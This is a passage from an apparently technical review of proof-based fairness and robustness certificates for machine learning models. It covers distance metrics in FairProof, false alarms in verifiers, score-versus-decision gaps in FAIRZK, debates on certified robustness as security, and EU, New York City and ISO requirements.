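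The meaning of a fairness certificate depends on how the auditor measures distance. Yadav and colleagues leave this choice to an expert in the field. Their own system gives sensitive features a weight of zero, so two people whose data differ only in sex are at distance zero from each other.

The fairness certificate doesn't account for features correlated with sex. Suppose a model approves a loan when c > 0, where c measures how continuous the applicant's employment has been. Let c be normally distributed with a mean of 1 among men and −1 among women, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model approves 84% of men and 16% of women. But it doesn't use sex as an input, so changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. A woman with c = −2 is rejected and has a fairness radius of 2. The certificate is exact, because a man with the same employment record would also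 be rejected.

If the expert decides that gaps in employment mostly reflect childcare and gives c a weight of zero too, all values of c are at distance zero from each other. The model is then unfair to every applicant at any distance. The model hasn't changed, and a proof of the arithmetic can't show which weight is right.

The units also matter, because FairProof measures each feature in standard deviations. Suppose an applicant would get a different decision with €10,000 more income. If incomes in the reference data have a standard deviation of €40,000, the radius is at most 0.25. If the reference data come from a narrower group of customers, with a standard deviation of €20,000, the limit is 0.5. A bank that chooses its own reference data can therefore increase its certified radii without changing any decisions.

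Standardising also puts people with rare characteristics farther from everyone else. If half of applicants own a home, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no feature is 0.5, so owners and non-owners are 2 units apart. If 1% receive a disability pension, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so recipients are about 10 units from everyone else. A fairness radius of 3 would cover a change in home ownership but not in pension status. Unless the auditor lists the pension as a sensitive feature, other applicants could still have a radius of 3 even if the model rejected every recipient.

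### Violations that an expert would accept

A counterexample proves that the network's label changes within the radius, but the change may be correct. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 that a verifier altered until the network read it as a 6. The altered image looks like a 6, so an expert wouldn't call this an error.

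Afzal and colleagues measured how common such false alarms are by running α,β-CROWN on networks that classify digits and colour photographs. They used groups of other classifiers in place of an expert, then checked the results for one network of each kind by eye. For the digit network, where each pixel could change by up to 0.03, their counts give 79 false alarms among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, although their text gives 12.86%. For the photograph network, the count was 35 out of 615, or 5.7%.

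They then allowed the digit network to give any label that at least three of nine other classifiers had given the original image. This raised the number of certified images only from 294 to 307, out of 993. Most of the network's failures were genuine, so false alarms hardly changed the overall result. False alarms matter more when an auditor rejects a model because of a single counterexample, which a person should then check.

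False alarms also show that a larger radius isn't always better. If a small change really turns a 0 into a 6, a network certified to give both images the same label must be wrong about at least one of them. The theorem of Mangal and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the true label doesn't change within the radius. In lending, an applicant whose income halves may deserve a different decision, so a very large fairness radius can mean the model ignores relevant information.

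### Scores and decisions

FAIRZK bounds the gap between two groups' average scores, which can differ from group disparity. Zhang and colleagues define disparity in terms of predictions, but then define the model's output as a sigmoid score and state that the difference in average output is exactly the disparity.

The two are equal if the output is always 0 or 1. They are also equal on average if the bank approves each applicant with a probability equal to the score, but then two applicants with identical data could get different decisions. Most lenders use a cut-off instead.

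Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49. The gap in average scores is 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the model approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so the disparity in approval rates is 1, the largest possible. The gap in average scores can also overstate the disparity. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.51, the gap is 0.48, but the model approves everybody and the disparity is zero.

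A steeper sigmoid would make the scores more like decisions, but it would also loosen the bound. Turning scores of 0.51 and 0.49 into 0.99 and 0.01 requires a sigmoid about 115 times as steep. The bound for logistic regression is proportional to the sigmoid's steepest slope, so it would become about 115 times as large. A real cut-off is a vertical step, for which the method gives no finite bound.

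This confusion did no harm in the published experiments, because every bound was above 1 and so limited neither quantity. It would matter if someone tightened the method and reported a bound of, say, 0.05. An auditor who needs the disparity in decisions should count decisions, as OATH does.

The auditor also has to choose which decisions to compare. Zhang and colleagues mention a second measure, equal opportunity, which compares only people who deserve the favourable outcome. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay a loan, a model that predicts repayment perfectly has no equal opportunity gap but a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. So a proof that one gap is small doesn't show that the other is small.

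### Robustness and security

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates aren't ready to protect deployed systems. One of its objections is that a certificate can't show whether an attacker has already changed the input.

A deployed system has only the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose an unaltered input is 1 unit from a flat decision boundary, and an attacker moves it 2.5 units straight across. The altered input is 1.5 units from the boundary on the wrong side, and it gets a certified radius of 1.5, larger than the unaltered input's radius of 1. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* (2026) studies whether attackers can obtain such certificates for a wrong class with changes too small for a person to notice.

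Mangal and colleagues, writing before Cullen and colleagues, explain that if the received input has a certified radius of ε and the attacker moved it by at most ε, the original input has the same label. A system can therefore refuse inputs without such a certificate or send them to a person. To get a different label past this check, the attacker must move the input by more than ε. If the original input would also have passed, the attacker must move it by at least 2ε, because the balls of radius ε around the two inputs have different labels and can't overlap.

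Both arguments are correct, but they differ on whether real attackers stay within ε, and many don't. Mangal and colleagues themselves list eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a car misread a stop sign. These change a small area of the image a lot, so they can easily exceed a small ε.

An attacker may also measure distance differently, a problem that Cullen and colleagues raise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing every value by one level out of 255 is invisible, but the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.52, three times a certified radius of 0.5, so the certificate does not cover it.

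Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, because a model that fails when someone alters an image invisibly is unlikely to be safe against stronger attacks. They also doubt that anyone can define in general what "looks the same to a person" means. A second model could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both models at once. The framework can cover some other changes, such as rotation, where a verifier limits the angle instead of the change in each pixel.

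This is a good defence of certificates as one test among several, but it gives less support to certifying someone else's finished model, which is what an auditor usually does. Mangal and colleagues consider certification most useful when the developer also trains the model for it.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to drop other precautions because they think the certificate covers every attack. It doesn't cover attacks such as theft of the model or tampering with the training data. An auditor can reduce this risk by also reporting the kinds of attack that the proof leaves out.

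These objections apply less to fairness audits, where the ball contains similar people rather than an attacker's options. The choice of features and units matters more in those audits.

### What rules and standards require in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err and against tampering with its training data. The article doesn't specify a norm, radius or method of proof, so a company could offer a certified bound as part of its evidence but doesn't have to. A model that gives everyone the same answer would also have trouble meeting the accuracy requirement.

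These duties don't yet apply to lenders and employers. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025; timeline last updated October 2026).

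New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires measured results. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For example, if a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

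A proven bound on the gap between groups' selection rates can't replace the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest, because the same gap can give very different ratios. If the gap is at most D and the highest rate is r, the ratio is at least 1 − D/r. With a gap of at most 5 percentage points and a highest rate of 50%, the ratio is at least 0.9. If the highest rate is 6%, the same bound guarantees a ratio of only about 0.17.

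For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This would reveal the disparity in the earlier example, where one group scores 0.51 and the other 0.49. If the groups are the same size, the median is 0.50, so everyone in one group scores above it and nobody in the other does. The impact ratio is therefore zero, even though the average scores differ by only 0.02.

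The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, comes closest to accepting proven bounds. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. The standard is voluntary and sets no minimum radius, so whoever commissions an assessment must still choose the property, the distance and the inputs.
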